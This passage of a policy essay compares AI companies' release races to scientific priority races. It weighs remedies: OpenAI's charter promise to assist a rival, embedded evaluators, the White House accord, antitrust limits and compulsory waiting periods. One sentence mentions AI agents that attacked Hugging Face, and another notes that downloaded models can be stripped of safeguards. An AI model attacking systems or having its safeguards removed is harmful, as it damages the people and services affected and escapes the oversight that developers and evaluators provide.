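AI has one advantage over a dangerous virus in that a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Withdrawal can't undo harm the model has already caused, and is no longer possible once the developer releases the model's weights for anyone to download, as Moonshot planned to do with Kimi K3.

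Oversight is also stronger in science, although only slightly in some fields. A biologist who wants to infect volunteers normally has to persuade an ethics board first, and a journal can refuse the paper afterwards. He Jiankui got around ethics review, but journals refused his paper. An AI developer mostly decides for itself when a model is ready, under a policy it can rewrite. Customers could punish a careless developer roughly as journals punished He Jiankui, but only if they knew what it had done.

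New laws may supply some of that knowledge. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose certain safety information, and the Civitas Institute argues that informed customers can make a competitive market produce safe AI. That argument is plausible for faults that customers experience themselves, but less so for dangers to third parties. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

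### Scientific priority or ordinary business?

The best argument for the analogy is that many people who build AI models are scientists. They trained in a profession that honours whoever makes a discovery first, so they may rush towards a result that their company has no plans to sell. Their employers may also believe in a prize that can be won only once. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms see enormous value in reaching AGI first, and for a firm that does, each release is a step in a priority race.

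Both groups may also be too afraid of coming second. Structural biologists overestimate how much being scooped would harm them, and AI executives could be making a similar mistake, given how often the lead changes and how well some late models sell. But nobody seems to have asked the executives what they expect to lose and compared their answers with what happened.

Executives who correctly judge how much they would lose by coming second could still race. Choi and colleagues describe cases where each firm launches early only because it expects the other to, and both would wait if each trusted the other to do the same. Showing these executives that second place isn't so bad would do little good, because they still couldn't rely on their rival to wait.

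The best argument against the analogy is that ordinary commercial competition may fully explain AI release races. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms care only about profit and still launch too early under some conditions. Competition for customers and investors can likewise explain the launch pressure reported at AI companies, even if nobody there wants scientific credit. If so, the history of product safety might be a better guide than the history of science.

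That history includes stronger evidence than any of the laboratory accidents. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported on Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. It concluded that great financial pressure to compete with a new Airbus model had led Boeing to try to cut costs and keep to the schedule. None of the three laboratory investigations identified a rival as a source of such pressure.

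The history of commercial products is also somewhat encouraging, because companies face lawsuits, recalls and regulators who can ground an aircraft. Industrial researchers also report taking more precautions than university researchers do. These protections work best when the victims can be identified and the company can afford to compensate them. Their record is a poor guide to a disaster that would bankrupt any company responsible, or to harm that nobody can trace to a particular model.

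Most AI launches seem more like ordinary product launches than priority races. Testing records could show how much the wish for priority adds to commercial pressure. If developers shorten their tests mainly before launching products that compete with a rival's, commercial pressure is probably the cause. If they also shorten them before announcing scientific results they don't intend to sell, the wish to be first probably contributes too.

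## Whether a release race could be defused in the same ways

Journals can protect a scientist who finishes second because they control part of her reward. An AI developer's reward comes from customers and investors who decide for themselves, so nobody can promise that they will treat the second model like the first. The other scientific remedies also relied on a third party, such as a funder or the owner of a shared machine, and AI developers mostly lack one.

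### Protecting the runner-up

Large buyers could help a little. A government department or a bank could announce that, before signing a contract, it will compare every model released within three months of the first. A developer that needed another month for testing could then still win the contract. But the buyer might have to go without a better model for up to three months. Many customers can also switch models at any time, so they have no long contract to offer. Coming second may already do only limited damage to a developer, as the demand for Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests.

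Regulators can do more because they can hold back the first model. American officials did something like this in 2026, when, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release. This made it harder for OpenAI to win Anthropic's customers with an equally capable, unrestricted model.

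Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions two possible permanent referees: a White House plan to vet the most capable models before wide release, and a standards body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed. If a referee tested models in order of arrival, developers would race to join the queue, much as scientists might race to submit a registered report. Testing models in quarterly batches would remove the reward for arriving early in the quarter, but the deadline would give a developer running late a reason to skip precautions, as a late genome team did.

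### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing AGI might become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

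In the precipice model, a company that would help a rival has low enmity, meaning it doesn't much mind if the rival wins safely. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, lowering enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8, so the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. The leader can be more careful because the team behind has less reason to take risks to overtake it.

The promise works only if the leader believes it, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and likely to finish first. In a close race, where the clause is most needed, each company can think it is ahead, which makes the clause unlikely to apply. Anthropic's newer commitments to delay have a similar weakness.

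The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) that requires the new company to publish the charter. The campaign group Not For Private Gain counts the promise among the commitments that survived the restructuring. But according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for a rival. Having to publish the promise is also a weaker obligation than having to keep it, and OpenAI does not appear to have ever acted on it.

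Developers could instead build a model together and share the proceeds. They would have no reason to race each other, though they could still race developers outside the project. CERN's two Higgs teams shared a collider that neither could have built alone, but the leading AI companies already have their own models and customers to protect. Joint safety research would be easier to arrange, because every participant can use the results without giving up its lead. But it would not give anyone more time to apply those results before a launch.

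### The letter and the essay

In an open letter published on 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter had 1,324 signatures, and the programmer Willison lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the signatories.

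The letter's signatories wanted to make it possible to slow down later. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The letter required nothing of their employers, which probably made it easier to sign. OpenAI endorsed it as a company. Its statement, reproduced by the blogger Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, places the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

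Amodei wanted to start sooner. In his September essay, he argued that AI was already speeding up its own development and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do enormous damage. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He wrote that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

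He proposed three steps. Grech (2026) reports in *Dario Is Right* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him within hours, and that Altman promised to match the first step. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Hassabis also endorsed some version of the plan.

| Step | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Each company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's | Evaluators from METR began work inside Anthropic; OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors |
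| Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Six companies agreed to meet about standards, but set no limit on pace |
| Democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments | The White House took steps to set up an incident hotline with China |

On 30 November, Amodei followed up by proposing legislation, and OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that no new laws had passed in the eleven weeks since the first essay.

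### Why rivals can't simply agree

AI companies that agree to slow down have to worry about competition law, unlike the flu researchers who paused their work on H5N1. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that American courts treat an agreement between competitors as automatically illegal if its only purpose is to restrict output. A joint promise to slow down could fall into this category, and a good safety reason would probably not make it legal. If the restriction is part of a genuine collaboration, courts instead weigh its benefits against its harms.

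Companies can probably share reports of attacks or newly discovered weaknesses legally, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, and any company may slow down on its own. Sharing warnings does little to ease a race, though. Agreeing on release dates could help a great deal, but agreements on dates or the pace of development are legally much riskier.

Amodei suggested that the government could mediate or waive the restrictions. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep new competitors out. The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any company with a specific concern.

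Friendlier guidance from officials would not stop private lawsuits. *The Buist lawsuit* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes one, filed six days after Amodei's essay, that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent company of conspiring to slow development. The plaintiff may struggle to show that such a recent agreement, if there was one, had already harmed consumers. Still, the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to avoid even discussing a slowdown. A law ordering each company to wait would remove much of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal.

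### Auditors, journals and review boards

A company that slows down also needs to know whether its rivals are doing the same. Launches alone don't show this.

Embedded evaluators could find out, because they see a company more closely than a journal's reviewers ever see a laboratory. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have offices at Anthropic and access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They can publish their findings without approval, though Anthropic may redact some kinds of information, such as customer data. OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes them but argues that they fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised.

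Evaluators' reports could calm a race or intensify it. If the reports showed that all of Anthropic's close rivals had good protection, Anthropic's promise to delay until it matches them could take effect. But a bad report on a rival could allow OpenAI to relax its own safeguards.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also relies on outside assessment. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. President Trump described it as "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce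 it in court.

An ethics board or a journal has a veto, but an auditor under the accord cannot stop a launch. It reports to a committee of the company's own board. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties.

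Martin Cline's case supports Karpf. Independent expert reviewers objected to Cline's gene therapy, but they had no power to stop him, and he went ahead.

Independence still matters, because a company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But according to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying Accenture, one of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. Accenture is big enough to survive without that money, but might not want to lose it.

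Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei's November proposals include independent tests and government authority to block unsafe models. That authority would give outside testing more force and make the system more like an ethics board than a journal, because the government could act before any harm occurred.

### Why a rule for everyone removes the penalty for care

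Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and waits 75 days to study a new model before using it to build the next one. If it waits alone, its lead shrinks to about two weeks. If the law makes both developers wait 75 days, the first developer loses some time and revenue but keeps its three-month lead.

Amodei has proposed a rule of this kind that would bar companies from using a new frontier model to develop its successors for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The company is willing to wait at least four times as long if its competitors must wait too, as we would expect if competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage.

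A rule can help even if it does not cover everyone. In the earlier worked example, a scientist with two equally fast rivals loses 11.3% of her project's value by taking a month for safety, compared with 2.0% if she had no rivals. If one rival has to wait as well, she loses 6.8%, so binding one rival removes almost half of the loss that competition adds.

A compulsory wait does not ensure that a company uses the time well. The company could leave the new model untouched for 75 days and assign its testers to other work, so auditors would still have to check what it did in the meantime. But the rule sets the earliest date for going ahead, not the latest, so it would not rush testers the way the FDA's deadlines may have rushed its reviewers. Precautions that mainly protect outsiders would still need a direct requirement or liability.

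### The case against slowing down

Some opponents think the big companies want rules that protect them from competition. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" and argued that large developers can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes the related objection that a company can gain an advantage by getting the state to impose the company's own constraints on its rivals.

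Both objections have some force. A compulsory wait preserves the order of the race, which suits whoever is ahead. But any rule that keeps a careful company from falling behind has to hold its rivals to the same constraints, so we can't judge from the form of the proposal whether the motive is selfish. Limiting the rule to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but it would miss dangers from smaller models, which customers can sometimes download and strip of their safeguards.

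Other critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. If it worked, a ban would end a race towards such systems, but it would depend on inspection even more than the plan does, because a company that secretly broke it would have no competitors.

Trump rejected any slowdown. Two days after Amodei's first essay, he called the idea behind it a "sick conspiracy", and he has argued that slowing down would give China an advantage. That is a real danger if only American companies slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind. If each 75-day wait delayed American progress by 75 days and Chinese developers kept their pace, three waits would use up the lead.

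The same article gives reasons to think that Chinese developers would slow down too. They learn from American models, partly by training their own on those models' answers, and the article estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They are also short of chips. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei wants to combine domestic rules with tighter export controls on chips, which would worsen the shortage.

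How much of its lead America would lose depends on what it delays. If American companies kept developing models but released them later, Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or widen. Limiting computing power or automated research would probably use up part of the lead, though ChinaTalk estimates that America would still be ahead. Amodei's waiting period is this kind of limit, so it would put more of the lead at risk than delaying releases would. But delaying releases would not slow the development of more dangerous models inside the companies.
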